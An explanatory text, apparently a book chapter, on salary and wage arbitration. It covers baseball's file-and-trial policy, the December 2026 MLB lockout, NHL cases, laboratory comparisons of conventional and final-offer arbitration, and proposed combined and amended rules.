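### Clubs that stop negotiating

Some baseball clubs follow a policy called "file and trial". Once the club and player have exchanged salary figures, the club won't discuss a one-year contract and goes to a hearing instead. CBS Sports described the Tigers as one of these clubs, so a hearing was almost certain once Skubal had filed.

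If the two sides keep talking after they exchange figures, they are likely to settle near the midpoint, which rewards extreme figures just as an arbitrator who splits the difference does. The final-offer rule penalizes such figures only at a hearing. A club's policy of refusing to talk after the deadline removes the reward. It also makes the deadline the last chance for an ordinary deal, which may help explain why so many players sign that day.

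Once both sides have filed their figures, though, the policy can lead to a hearing over a small difference. Cincinnati and Stephenson were $250,000 apart on a salary of more than $6.5 million, and Atlanta and Lee were $200,000 apart. Splitting the difference would have cost either side no more than $125,000. If a club refused such a deal because of its policy, it must have been thinking of future negotiations, where players will believe the threat of a hearing only if the club has carried it out before. Hearings are also unpleasant, since the club has to argue in front of a player that he is worth less than he thinks and then rely on him all season.

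File and trial resembles a commitment, but a club can abandon it. Clubs also often make an exception for contracts longer than a year, which lets the two sides agree on terms that the panel couldn't award. A player might accept less money per year for security, and the club can agree without weakening its stance on one-year deals.

### Do panels even out the wins?

An arbitrator who must choose one side's offer can't compromise within a case, but she could balance her rulings by siding with a player one week and a club the next. She would have a motive, since the league and the union jointly choose the arbitrators.

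A roughly even record wouldn't be evidence of this, because the basic model predicts one anyway. Over the long run, clubs have won 57 percent of cases, with 362 wins to the players' 278. If every case were a coin toss, a lead that large for either side would happen only about once in a thousand tries.

Players ought to be more cautious than clubs, because a player has one short career while a club pays a whole roster, so caution doesn't easily explain the clubs' lead. Perhaps players are too optimistic, or clubs prepare better. Players may also have reason to ask for more than is good for their own chances, because other players can cite a high award in their own cases. Arbitrators may also be biased.

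The order of the 2026 decisions gives no clear sign of balancing. Players won the first five cases. The clubs' first victory came against Akin, as the Associated Press reported, and the last six cases split evenly. Different panels heard these cases, so the records of individual arbitrators are better evidence. Jeanne Charles and Walt De Treux both sat on the panel that gave Skubal his $32 million. Charles later sat on the panel that ruled against Akin, and De Treux on the one that ruled against Faucher. Balancing would produce that pattern, but so would weaker cases from Akin and Faucher. Convincing evidence of balancing would have to show that an arbitrator's last decision helps predict the next one after allowing for the strength of each player's case.

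Players and teams both win expensive cases, too. theScore's *Highest salaries awarded in Major League Baseball salary arbitration* lists fifteen salaries of $10 million or more, and seven of them went to players who lost their cases.

### Ice hockey lets the arbitrator compromise

The National Hockey League uses conventional arbitration for players who have finished their first contracts but can't yet leave freely. The two sides submit figures shortly before a hearing in front of a single arbitrator.

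The player's and team's figures are much further apart in hockey than in baseball. In 2023, the goaltender Ilya Samsonov asked for $4.9 million, the Toronto Maple Leafs proposed $2.4 million, and the arbitrator awarded $3.55 million. The same summer, Jeremy Swayman asked for $4.8 million, the Boston Bruins proposed $2 million, and the arbitrator awarded $3.475 million. The gaps were 68 and 82 percent of the midpoint. Skubal's gap, the largest ever in baseball in dollars, was only 51 percent.

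Both awards were within $100,000 of the midpoint. The arbitrators may have split the difference, or, as Farber argued, the parties may have placed their figures on either side of the award they expected. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right. Like New Jersey's police cases after 1996, they fit the prediction that conventional arbitration leads parties to take more extreme positions.

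Yet hockey players and clubs usually settle. About twenty players filed for arbitration in 2023, and only a handful needed an award. Baseball's 7 percent isn't directly comparable, because it counts nearly everyone who was eligible and still unsigned on deadline day, while hockey's count includes only players who chose to file. Bargaining also differs because hockey limits each club's total payroll and lets clubs walk away from some large awards, which makes the player a free agent. Still, extreme figures don't seem to stop hockey's negotiators from making deals. One reason may be that they submit the figures two days before the hearing, after most of the serious bargaining is over.

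### The lockout of December 2026

Baseball's arbitration rules are part of a five-year labor agreement that expired on December 1, 2026. Feinsand (2026) reported in *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* that the league locked out the players at 12:01 the next morning, Eastern time, with no further meetings planned. A lockout stops clubs from signing, trading or even communicating with major league players, according to Sports Illustrated's *Why Is There an MLB Lockout?* (2026). Clubs and players therefore can't hold their usual salary talks, and the January exchange of figures will be delayed unless they reach a new agreement first. After the previous lockout ended in March 2022, some hearings took place once the season had started.

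The main dispute is over a salary cap, a firm limit on what each club may spend on players. Owners proposed one in May for the first time since 1994, and the union has vowed never to accept it. In November the owners offered to delay the cap until 2028 and set it at $258.2 million, with a minimum payroll of $180.2 million. The union rejected that too, according to Sports Illustrated's *MLB's New Proposal Does Nothing to Bridge Main Divide With Players* (2026). On November 23 the union proposed instead that clubs share all media revenue equally without a cap, TSN's *With MLB sticking by salary cap, players counter* (2026) reports.

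The union wants to keep and extend salary arbitration. ESPN's *MLBPA makes 1st proposal in collective bargaining negotiations* lists the union's demands from May. The share of players who qualify after two years would rise from 22 to 44 percent. Panel awards would be guaranteed, which would make a hearing safer for players. When comparing a player with others, a panel would treat salaries from 2026 and earlier as 20 percent higher than they were, with the increase capped at $2 million each. A $9 million salary would count as $10.8 million, so the same evidence would support a larger award.

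Clubs would also have to offer at least $3 million to any player in arbitration. Seven of the eighteen players who exchanged figures in 2026 asked for less than that, so the new minimum would have exceeded their requests and left them little to arbitrate.

The baseball owners' first proposal didn't address the union's demands on arbitration, according to *MLB owners propose a salary cap for the first time* (Blum, 2026). The owners' 1994 cap plan would have abolished salary arbitration, but the league's summaries of its 2026 proposals, collected under the heading MLB's *DOMESTIC AMATEUR PROPOSAL*, don't mention abolishing it.

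A salary cap could change arbitration even if the arbitration rules stayed the same. In June the league proposed limiting a free agent who changes clubs to $36.8 million in the first season of the cap, and to raises of 5 percent a year after that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *MLB proposes limiting most free agent contracts to 5 years* (2026). That would put a ceiling on the free-agent salaries that a player like Skubal could cite. Every award would also use up part of a fixed payroll. A panel that gave one player an extra $13 million could force his club to drop other players, but under the current rules panels aren't supposed to consider what a club can afford.

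Within hours of the lockout, union leaders promised to resist, PBS News reported in *Hours after MLB starts lockout* (2026). Blum expected serious talks to begin only in late February or early March 2027, when both sides would be close to losing money from canceled games.

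## Laboratory comparisons of the two rules

Hockey players and clubs file more extreme figures than baseball's do, but the two sports also differ in their payroll limits, deadlines and eligibility rules. In a laboratory, a researcher can remove these differences. Every pair of negotiators divides the same sum, loses the same amount if talks fail and faces an arbitrator whose ideal award is drawn from the same distribution, so only the arbitration rule changes. The researcher can also see every offer, which researchers couldn't do in the field studies of New York and Ontario. But the negotiators are usually students bargaining over a few dollars, and they don't have to answer to union members or taxpayers.

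### When a computer makes the award

In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (1990, final version 1992), Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues used a computer as the arbitrator. Pairs of subjects exchanged offers until they agreed or ran out of time, and neither knew how much money the other stood to make. At first they bargained without arbitration, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. In later rounds, the computer drew an ideal award at random whenever a pair failed to agree. Under conventional arbitration it imposed that award, and under final-offer arbitration it imposed whichever offer was closer to it.

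In *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos, 2005), conventional arbitration raised the dispute rate from 11.2 percent to 33.8 percent. *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024) reports that disputes were 10 percentage points more common under the final-offer rule than under the conventional rule when the draws came from the same distribution under both.

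Ashenfelter and colleagues also varied how unpredictable the conventional awards were, and found fewer disputes when the awards varied more. Farber and Katz's formula for the bargaining range predicts this if negotiators dislike risk. Bolton and Katok pointed out that the same result would occur if people enjoyed small gambles but not large ones.

The higher dispute rate under the final-offer rule may come partly from what the subjects knew about past awards. Under the conventional rule, they saw 100 of the arbitrator's earlier draws, while under the final-offer rule they saw pairs of earlier offers and which one had won. Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, noted that the final-offer list hides the arbitrator's most extreme opinions, because no award can fall outside the two offers. Subjects might have overestimated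 how predictable the arbitrator was, which would have narrowed the bargaining range.

Dickinson therefore showed his subjects the same kind of list under every rule. His 48 pairs of students at Utah State University bargained over $2 a round for 20 rounds. They spent five rounds without arbitration, five under each of the two main rules and five under a combination of them. Disputes were again more common under the final-offer rule than under the conventional one, but the evidence was weaker. If the rule made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 13 percent of the time. In statistical models, the figure was 4 or 24 percent, depending on which other factors were included.

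Dickinson blamed optimism for the extra disputes under the final-offer rule. He argued that a negotiator who believes the arbitrator leans his way thinks his whole offer will probably win, so he finds the final-offer rule more attractive than a conventional award. This effect depends on how far apart the offers are. Subjects bargained over a number that they expected to be around 500, the arbitrator's draws had a standard deviation of 60, and final offers were about 150 points (2.5 standard deviations) apart. When Dickinson later asked thirty other pairs what the arbitrator would think fair, the two sides' average answers were 58 points apart. Given these numbers, the two sides would expect awards 58 points apart under the conventional rule and about 55 points apart under the final-offer rule, so optimism of this size should have caused slightly fewer disputes under the final-offer rule.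 His explanation works better for pairs whose offers were unusually far apart.

Kritikos's more basic objection to using a computer was that, under the conventional rule, the computers in these experiments ignored the offers, so w in the weighted-average formula was 1. Stevens had designed the final-offer rule for arbitrators who split the difference. Because subjects couldn't raise an award by exaggerating, the experiments tested his rule without the main cause of the chilling effect it was meant to fix.

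### When a person makes the award

Kritikos used human arbitrators instead. He recruited 300 undergraduates at the European University Viadrina in Germany and assigned 50 pairs to each of three groups: no arbitration, conventional arbitration and final-offer arbitration. Each pair bargained once, taking turns to propose a division of 259 units, worth about €13. Each proposal after the second cost the pair 10 units. Either player could end the talks, which left both with nothing in the group without arbitration. In the other two groups, the pair then paid another 10 units, and a graduate student read the record of their offers and decided the division.

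Disputes occurred in 8 percent of negotiations without arbitration, 34 percent under the conventional rule and 14 percent under the final-offer rule. The difference between the two arbitration rules is unlikely to be due to chance, although there were only 17 disputes under the conventional rule and 7 under the final-offer rule.

The arbitrators treated demanding players, those whose first claim was above the median, very differently under the two rules. Under the conventional rule, 12 of the 17 disputes were between a demanding player and one whose first claim was below the median. In 11 of these, the arbitrator gave the demanding player the larger share, 58 percent on average. Demanding players had got almost the same share, 59 percent, when they negotiated unequal deals without an arbitrator. In the other five disputes, both players were demanding, and the arbitrators divided the money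 equally.

Under the final-offer rule, the arbitrators chose the offer closer to an equal split in all seven disputes. Players seem to have expected this. The demanding player called in the arbitrator in only two of these disputes, compared with 9 of those 12 mixed disputes under the conventional rule.

These arbitrators knew only the size of the sum and what each player had offered. Neither player had worked harder, needed the money more or could cite a comparable town, so an equal split was the only obvious standard. An arbitrator who has to weigh a town's tax base against police pay across the county is much harder to predict.

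### When one side knows more

Negotiators often know things about their own case that the other side doesn't. Dorobiala and colleagues built this into an experiment with 204 undergraduates at the University of Alabama. In each of 15 rounds, a claimant sought money from a payer. One claimant in three had a strong claim, for which the computer arbitrator's ideal award would be between $2.50 and $5.00. The others had weak claims, worth between $0.50 and $3.00. Claimants knew which kind they had, but payers knew only the odds. The payer made one settlement offer, and if the claimant refused it, both went to arbitration and paid $0.75 each.

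Dorobiala and colleagues compared conventional arbitration with two versions of final-offer arbitration. In one version, the payer made a settlement offer before either side submitted a final offer to the arbitrator. In the other, both sides submitted final offers first, saw each other's, and could then settle. Dispute rates were 41 percent under conventional arbitration, 56 percent when bargaining came before the final offers, and 37 percent when it came after. The difference between 41 and 37 percent could easily be due to chance.

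Under the conventional rule, a weak claim is worth $1.75 on average, or $1.00 after the cost of arbitration, so a weak claimant should accept anything above $1.00. A strong claimant won't settle for less than $3.00. Since most claims are weak, the payer does best to offer a little over $1.00 and go to arbitration with the claimants who refuse.

Under the final-offer rule with bargaining first, the same offer fails. The payer would assume that anyone who refuses has a strong claim, so he would submit a final offer of $2.50, the lowest award that a strong claim could justify. But this makes refusing attractive to weak claimants too. A weak claimant who refuses and asks the arbitrator for $3.00 gets the payer's $2.50 nine times out of ten and her own $3.00 otherwise. After costs, she averages $1.80, so the payer has to offer at least that much to settle with her. Many payers didn't work this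 out, and 35 percent of their offers were too low even for a weak claimant, compared with 5 percent under the conventional rule.

When final offers come first, they help the payer tell strong claims from weak ones. A claimant who asks for $3.00 reveals that her claim is weak, while one who asks for $5.00 either has a strong claim or is bluffing. Claimants with strong claims got good settlement offers more often in this version, and only 54 percent of them went to arbitration, compared with 86 percent under the conventional rule.

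The default rules of the American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, have the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time to bargain afterward. Baseball's January exchange of figures also leaves time to bargain, except at file-and-trial clubs, where talks about a one-year deal come before the exchange, as in the Alabama version with the most disputes. The comparison is loose, though, because Dorobiala and colleagues think private information matters little in baseball, where statistics and salaries are public.

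The benefit of bargaining after the final offers may also depend on who proposes the settlement. Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening (2025), in *Dispute Resolution in the Signaling Model*, ran the same experiment but had the claimant make a demand instead of the payer making an offer. Disputes were 10 percentage points more common under final-offer arbitration than under the conventional rule when bargaining came before the final offers, and 6 points more common when it came after them, though the latter difference was only marginally significant.

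### Why the results conflict

Four of the five experiments below used a computer arbitrator, and only Kritikos found a large advantage for the final-offer rule. The figure for Dickinson covers two of his experiments.

| Experiment | Arbitrator | When the parties could settle | Disputes under the final-offer rule, compared with the conventional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | Computer | Before final offers | 10 points more |
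| Dickinson | Computer | Before final offers | 5 to 7 points more |
| Kritikos | Graduate students | Until a player's last offer became final | 20 points fewer |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Computer | Before final offers | 15 points more |
| Dorobiala and colleagues | Computer | After final offers | 4 points fewer |
| Pecorino and colleagues | Computer | Before final offers | 10 points more |
| Pecorino and colleagues | Computer | After final offers | 6 points more |

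The cost of a dispute strongly affects how many disputes occur, but it doesn't easily explain why the researchers disagree about the rules, because each of them set the same cost under both. Private information about the strength of a claim doesn't explain the disagreement either, because when bargaining came first, there were more disputes under the final-offer rule whether or not one side had such information.

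Timing explains part of the conflict. In Kritikos's experiment, a player's last offer in the talks automatically became the final offer, so nobody could take back a concession before the arbitrator saw it. Iowa's labor board had a similar rule, and disputes were rare there too. But when Pecorino and colleagues varied the timing, it made a difference of only 4 points, so it probably can't account for a result as different as Kritikos's.

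The remaining possible explanation is the arbitrator. If human arbitrators chill negotiation by rewarding stubbornness, they should cause more disputes under the conventional rule than a computer that ignores the offers. Yet the conventional dispute rate was 34 percent both for Kritikos's human arbitrators and for the computer that Ashenfelter and colleagues used. The dispute rates differed far more under the final-offer rule. Kritikos's players could guess that an arbitrator would choose the more equal offer, so a demanding player could expect to lose and had a strong reason to settle. A player facing the computer's random draw might win with almost any offer.

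This is the most convincing explanation, although Kritikos's experiment differed from the others in many ways and none of these researchers varied predictability alone under the final-offer rule. If it is right, players in his experiment settled because they knew what the arbitrator would do, which is nearly the opposite of the reason Stevens gave for why the rule would work. Iowa's negotiators also often settled after reading a fact-finder's recommendation, which the arbitrator would probably choose.

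### Learning to settle

Most of these experiments measured disputes over many rounds, but people also change how they bargain as they gain experience. Bolton and Katok tested their idea that arbitration slows this learning. Pairs of students at Penn State divided 100 chips, worth 24 cents each, in 12 rounds with the same partner. In each round, both proposed a division, saw the other's proposal and decided whether to accept it or insist on their own. If both insisted, 25 of the pairs got nothing for that round, while another 25 got an award from a computer. The award averaged 45 chips for each player and never exceeded 50, so neither could do better in arbitration than with an equal split.

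Disputes fell in both groups, from 18 percent in the first six rounds to 7 percent in the last six without arbitration, and from 37 to 22 percent with it. The decline with arbitration was smaller as a proportion but larger in percentage points, so these figures alone don't show which group learned faster.

The offers are better evidence. Proposals in both groups started about 20 chips apart, and after each dispute the gap shrank by about 9 chips without arbitration but by only 2 with it. In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, each past dispute lowered the chance of another by about 16 percentage points without arbitration and 10 with it, though that difference was statistically clear in only two of their three estimation methods.

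Bolton and Katok then had 106 other pairs bargain for six rounds without an arbitrator and six with one. They divided them into four groups, each with a different kind of arbitrator. Disputes increased in every group once arbitration became available, even though the players had practiced settling without it. The increase was smallest, from 12 to 22 percent, when the arbitrator awarded each player an average of only 40 chips. It was largest, from 14 to 67 percent, when the arbitrator favored one player by an average of 65 chips to 35. Bolton and Katok found that players learned more slowly with arbitration in three of the groups, but found no clear evidence of this in the group with the biased arbitrator.

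With or without arbitration, a dispute made the next one less likely. Arbitration weakened this effect because players who failed to agree lost only a few chips instead of everything. This narcotic effect differs from the one Wirtz described.

Dickinson, McEvoy and Bruner (2022), in *The impact of sleep restriction on interpersonal conflict resolution*, found something closer to Wirtz's version. They randomly assigned people to a week of sufficient or insufficient sleep, then had them bargain in pairs under the final-offer rule. Pairs that had used arbitration in earlier rounds were less likely to settle in later ones, and the effect was stronger for sleepier pairs. Dickinson and colleagues suggested that tired people may be more optimistic about the award or may find it easier to let someone else decide.

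Bolton and Katok's results point the other way, possibly in part because a dispute in their main experiment cost a pair 10 chips on average. Arbitration in the sleep study cost nothing, so subjects there had less reason to avoid it the next time. The sleep study also used only the final-offer rule, so it can't show whether conventional arbitration is less habit-forming.

### Closer offers and fairer settlements

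The experiments don't support the claim that final-offer arbitration generally reduces disputes. It could still make demands more reasonable, either by bringing the offers closer together or by producing fairer settlements.

The evidence on offers is mixed. In Kritikos's experiment, opening claims were more moderate under the final-offer rule than under the conventional rule, averaging 69 percent of the money compared with 74 percent. They also averaged 69 percent without arbitration. Under the final-offer rule, 20 percent of players opened by claiming more than 200 of the 259 units, compared with 36 percent under the conventional rule. But when talks failed, the more demanding players' last claims were similar under both rules, averaging 67 percent under the conventional rule and 65 percent under the final-offer rule.

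Dickinson's subjects made final offers about equally far apart under every rule. This isn't a fair test, though, because his computer ignored the offers under the conventional rule, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. The gap between offers did roughly match what the basic model predicts for people who don't mind risk.

The final-offer rule pulls offers toward what the arbitrator is likely to think, which may be far from an equal split. In *Final Offer Arbitration with Asymmetric Evidence*, Kim, Promi and colleagues (2025) varied how strong each side's case was. Their subjects mostly adjusted their offers in the direction theory predicts, and became more aggressive as the arbitrator's likely views became more skewed in their favor. A union with a sympathetic arbitrator can therefore make a large demand without much risk.

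In Kritikos's results on fairness, 38 percent of all pairs in the group without arbitration negotiated an equal split, compared with 54 percent under the conventional rule and 78 percent under the final-offer rule. Much of the difference between the two arbitration rules comes from how many pairs settled at all. Among pairs that did settle, 82 percent divided the money equally under the conventional rule and 91 percent under the final-offer rule. Including the arbitrators' awards, 66 percent of all pairs ended with an equal split under the conventional rule and 82 percent under the final-offer rule.

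Equal splits were a sensible measure of fairness in that experiment because neither player had a better claim to the money. Kritikos thought final-offer arbitration would almost eliminate deals that depart from the accepted convention. That is a disadvantage when the convention doesn't suit the case, or when each side sincerely believes in a different one.

Some claimants in the Alabama experiment deserved more than others, so its results can be used to test fairness without assuming that an equal split is fair. On average, a strong claim was worth $2.00 more than a weak one. After arbitration costs, claimants with strong claims got $0.88 more than those with weak claims under the conventional rule, and $0.84 more under the final-offer rule with bargaining first. When bargaining came after the final offers, the gap was $1.31, so payments more closely reflected the strength of the claims.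 Dorobiala and colleagues found that the differences in claimants' payoffs between the rules could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it is probably because the payer learned something about the claim from the final offers before he proposed a settlement.

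## Rules redesigned to make offers converge

Under the ordinary final-offer rule, if a union and a city both expect the arbitrator's ideal award to be about 4 percent, the union still does best by asking for 5.25 percent and the city by offering 2.75. Game theorists have proposed changes to the rule that should in theory bring both offers to 4 percent, leaving the arbitrator nothing to decide.

### Combined arbitration

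Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill, who had shown in 1983 that final offers don't meet, proposed combined arbitration three years later in *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*. If the arbitrator's ideal award falls between the two offers, she must choose the closer offer. If it falls outside them, she imposes her ideal award, as she could under conventional arbitration. Suppose the city offers 3 percent and the union asks for 5:

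| Ideal award | Position | Actual award |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Below both offers | 2.5% |
| 3.6% | Between them, closer to the city's | 3% |
| 4.4% | Between them, closer to the union's | 5% |
| 5.8% | Above both offers | 5.8% |

If the offers meet or cross, the arbitrator again chooses the closer one. For example, if the city offers 4.2, the union asks for only 4 and the ideal award is 4.5, she awards 4.2. *Intrinsic Gap and Final-Double-Offer Arbitration* (Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues, 1992) describes a version in which she instead awards the average of the two offers, here 4.1.

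Under combined arbitration, a union gains nothing by asking for more when the ideal award is above its offer, because it gets the ideal award anyway. The increase helps only when the ideal award falls between the midpoint x and the union's offer u. But asking for more still moves the midpoint up, which loses the union as many close cases as under the ordinary rule. In the notation used earlier, where e is the city's offer, each extra point the union asks for changes the average award by:

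F(u) − F(x) − ½ × (u − e) × f(x)

F(u) − F(x) is the area under the bell curve between the midpoint and the union's offer. The term after it is the area of a rectangle with the same base and the height of the curve at the midpoint. If the midpoint is at the peak of the curve, the rectangle is larger, so the union does better by asking for less. The city has the same reason to offer more. Both sides want to keep their offers only when those offers are at the median. Brams and Merrill proved this for any continuous, single-peaked distribution that is symmetric about its median.

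However, the incentive to moderate is very weak. If the city offers 2.75, the union does best by asking for about 4.6, but its average award is then only 4.03, compared with 4 if it asks for 5.25.

Offers may also fail to converge when the arbitrator's possible valuations have two peaks instead of one, as the panel's probably did in Tarik Skubal's baseball case. Suppose that in a wage dispute the ideal award is equally likely to be 3 or 5 percent, and the city offers 4. A union that asks for 5.9 gets 5.9 when the ideal award is 5, and 3 when it is 3. It averages 4.45, so it has no reason to match the city's offer.

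### Amended final-offer arbitration

Zeng (2002), in *An amendment to final-offer arbitration*, proposed a different change and published it in full the following year. The closer offer still wins, but it doesn't become the award. The arbitrator starts from her ideal award and moves away from the losing offer by the distance between the two:

award = 2 × ideal award − losing offer

Suppose the city offers 3 and the ideal award is 4. If the union asks for 6, the city wins and the award is 2 × 4 − 6 = 2, which is less than the city offered. If the union asks for 4.5, it wins and gets 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. It would also have won 5 by asking for 4.2.

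Zeng borrowed the idea from the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, so she gains nothing by bidding less than the item is worth to her. Similarly, in amended arbitration, a moderate offer improves a party's chance of winning without reducing what it gets if it wins. But a losing bidder pays nothing, while a party that loses an arbitration is penalized for exaggerating.

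If M is the mean of the ideal award, the average award under the amended rule is:

2 × M − u × F(x) − e × [1 − F(x)]

Whenever the union asks for more than the city offers, raising its demand lowers this average. The city can also lower it by offering more, so both sides want to close the gap. They can settle only at M, which is 4 here. If both offered 3.5, the union could ask for slightly more, force a decision and average about 4.5. At 4, neither side can gain by moving. This holds even when the distribution has two peaks, because only the mean matters.

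The table below compares the rules when the city offers 4 and the ideal award follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The last three columns give the average award.

| Union asks for | Ordinary rule | Combined | Amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| 4.5% | 4.20% | 4.00% | 3.70% |
| 5% | 4.31% | 3.99% | 3.31% |
| 6% | 4.32% | 3.93% | 2.32% |

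A party that exaggerates its offer gains under the ordinary rule but loses a lot under the amended rule. Under combined arbitration, a union can ask for a full point too much and lose less than a hundredth of a point on average.

The amended rule's penalty can produce strange awards. In the earlier example, the arbitrator thinks 4 percent is right and the union asks for 4.5, but she has to award 5. The award is as far from her ideal as the losing offer is, even if the loser made an honest mistake about what she would think.

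### Double-offer arbitration

Combined arbitration can also fail to make offers converge when the parties make honest mistakes about the arbitrator's ideal award. Zeng and colleagues considered two parties who don't mind risk and don't know what the other expects. If the union expects the ideal award to be 4.5 and the city expects 3.5, they offer those amounts, and no deal looks better to both than a hearing. Conventional and ordinary final-offer arbitration have the same problem.

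Zeng and colleagues proposed a rule under which each side submits an offer and a separate estimate of the arbitrator's ideal award. Suppose the union asks for 5 and estimates 4.4, while the city offers 3 and estimates 3.8. If the ideal award is 4.2, the union's estimate is closer, so the union gets its 5. When the union's estimate is no higher than the city's, the side whose offer is closer to its own estimate gets its offer. They showed that the rule can leave a bargaining range even when both sides are too optimistic, provided each side judges arbitration by the worst offer the other could make.

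This was a forerunner of double-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a primary and a secondary offer. Dickinson explains in his 2014 review that the arbitrator gives credit for a secondary offer close to what she considers fair.

### Laboratory tests

Dickinson's 2004 experiment also tested combined arbitration. In theory, the final offers should have been 425 and 575 under the ordinary rule, and both 500 under combined arbitration. But Dickinson found no statistically clear difference between the offers under the two rules.

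Disputes were most common under combined arbitration and least common under conventional arbitration. If those two rules led to disputes equally often, chance would produce a gap that large about 2 percent of the time in one of his statistical models and 9 percent in the other. The difference between combined and ordinary final-offer arbitration was small enough to be due to chance.

The weak incentive could explain why the offers didn't converge. Each point was worth half a cent. A player who asked for 575 against an opponent who offered 500 would have lost only about half a cent per dispute on average. Players would have had trouble noticing such a small loss when awards often varied by 30 cents or more.

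The amended rule did better. Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004), in *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising*, ran 16 sessions, each with four University of Arkansas undergraduates. Pairs divided 100 experimental dollars, worth one real dollar, under either the amended or the ordinary rule. In the first 15 rounds they had to use arbitration, which was free. In the last 10 they could bargain for a minute first, and each lost 15 experimental dollars if they failed to agree. The computer's ideal award for a player could be anything from 0 to 100 in half the sessions and was either 25 or 75 in the rest, a two-peaked distribution of the kind that makes combined arbitration fail.

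| | Amended rule | Ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted request | 50 | 100 |
| Average request, ideal award from 0 to 100 | 50.6 | 56.4 |
| Average request, ideal award 25 or 75 | 51.5 | 56.1 |
| Negotiations that settled | 93% | 75% |

If the rules were equally likely to produce settlements, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1.4 percent of the time. The difference in average requests could easily be due to chance, but requests clustered around 50 under the amended rule and were scattered under the ordinary one. Deck and colleagues thought the clustering gave negotiators an obvious figure to settle on.

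The appeal of an equal split may also have helped. The amended rule should lead both players to ask for 50, which two students with no special claim to the money would probably also consider fair. Under the ordinary rule, that sense of fairness conflicts with the incentive to ask for everything, which may be why requests were so scattered. A better test would set the average ideal award at, for example, 70 and see whether requests moved to 70.

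*Amended final-offer arbitration over an uncertain value* (Deck, Farmer and Zeng, 2007) compared the amended rule with ordinary final-offer and conventional arbitration in a second experiment, where one party was uncertain of the settlement's value. The amended rule again performed better than the ordinary final-offer rule, but only weakly better than conventional arbitration. According to Dorobiala and colleagues, the dispute rate in that experiment was 12 percentage points lower under conventional arbitration than under the ordinary final-offer rule. Much of the amended rule's advantage in the first experiment may therefore reflect how badly the ordinary rule performs in this kind of laboratory test.

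### Why combined arbitration may have led to more disputes

A prediction about final offers doesn't predict how many negotiations will settle. If both sides expect their offers to meet at 500 under combined arbitration, arbitration no longer carries the risk that Stevens had relied on to make people settle. Dickinson's subjects also paid no fee to use it, so they could skip the bargaining and expect the same result.

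But the offers didn't converge, so combined arbitration was the riskiest of the three rules. With offers of 425 and 575, the standard deviation of the award is 60 points under conventional arbitration, 75 under the ordinary final-offer rule and 83 under the combined rule. Combined arbitration removes awards in the middle, as the ordinary rule does, but still allows extreme ones. Subjects who understood this and disliked risk should have settled more often under the combined rule.

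Some evidence suggests that subjects did respond to the risk under the basic rule. In *Dispute resolution with combined arbitration*, Dickinson (2001) compared this rule with two modified versions that reduced the uncertainty, and found fewer disputes under the basic rule. This weakens the argument that people failed to notice the risk, although the modified versions may have differed in other ways that mattered.

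Over-optimism fits the results better. If Dickinson's subjects were as optimistic as the pairs he questioned later, the awards the two sides expected would be 69 points apart under combined arbitration, compared with the 58 calculated earlier for conventional arbitration and the 55 for ordinary final-offer arbitration. An optimist expects to do well under the combined rule because he thinks he will win most of the cases in the middle and also hopes for an extreme award in his favor.

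This calculation can explain why combined arbitration had more disputes than conventional arbitration. But it uses other people's beliefs, because Dickinson didn't ask the original pairs what they expected.

Dickinson later measured beliefs and attitudes to risk in the same people. In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, subjects chose between safer and riskier lotteries, then bargained for 15 rounds. On average they were both cautious and optimistic. Optimists were more likely to end up in a dispute, while caution had no statistically clear effect. Dickinson concluded that designers should reduce uncertainty to limit optimism, rather than increase it to frighten people into settling. This is hard to reconcile with his 2001 result that the less uncertain versions of combined arbitration had more disputes.

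Complexity is harder to test because none of these experiments varied a rule's complexity while keeping its incentives the same. Dickinson's subjects read on-screen instructions for combined arbitration just before using it for five rounds. Deck and colleagues' subjects took a short quiz, had an on-screen payoff calculator and got 15 rounds of practice before they could bargain. They did well with the amended rule, which is at least as complicated as combined arbitration, so complexity may be a smaller problem once people have practiced. But mistakes also carry much heavier penalties under the amended rule, which makes them easier to learn from.

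### Whether anyone uses these rules

In 2004, Dickinson knew of no case where anyone had used combined arbitration. Armstrong noted the same year that the alternatives to the two main rules didn't seem to have come into use. Deck and colleagues suggested in *Amended Final-Offer Arbitration Outperforms Final-Offer Arbitration* (2007) that practitioners consider switching to the amended rule, but the updated version of Dickinson's review still describes the innovative procedures as not yet implemented.

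Two likely obstacles are the complexity of the rules and the difficulty a city would have explaining to taxpayers why it had to pay more than the union requested. The new rules also require the arbitrator to name an exact ideal award, whereas under the ordinary rule she only has to decide which offer is closer. If she dislikes the formula's result, she can change her figure after seeing the offers. Armstrong warned that arbitrators who are free to choose may not follow the official procedure, which would weaken the incentives meant to bring the offers together.

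For years, Iowa used a modified rule that let arbitrators choose a fact-finder's recommendation instead of either side's offer. Dickinson's review favors a similar but simpler approach, in which a third party makes a nonbinding recommendation before arbitration. In laboratory tests, this led to fewer disputes than conventional arbitration alone. It brought the two sides' positions closer even when the arbitrator later ignored the recommendation completely. Disputes were more common when the arbitrator gave the recommendation intermediate weight than when the final award mostly followed or mostly ignored it.

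## Medical bills in the United States: final-offer arbitration on a mass scale

The redesigned rules have been used only in laboratory experiments, but arbitrators now use the ordinary final-offer rule to decide how much American health insurers pay doctors and hospitals they have no contract with. In the second half of 2025, arbitrators decided more than 6,000 of these disputes each day, almost ten times as many as baseball arbitrators have decided in total since 1974.

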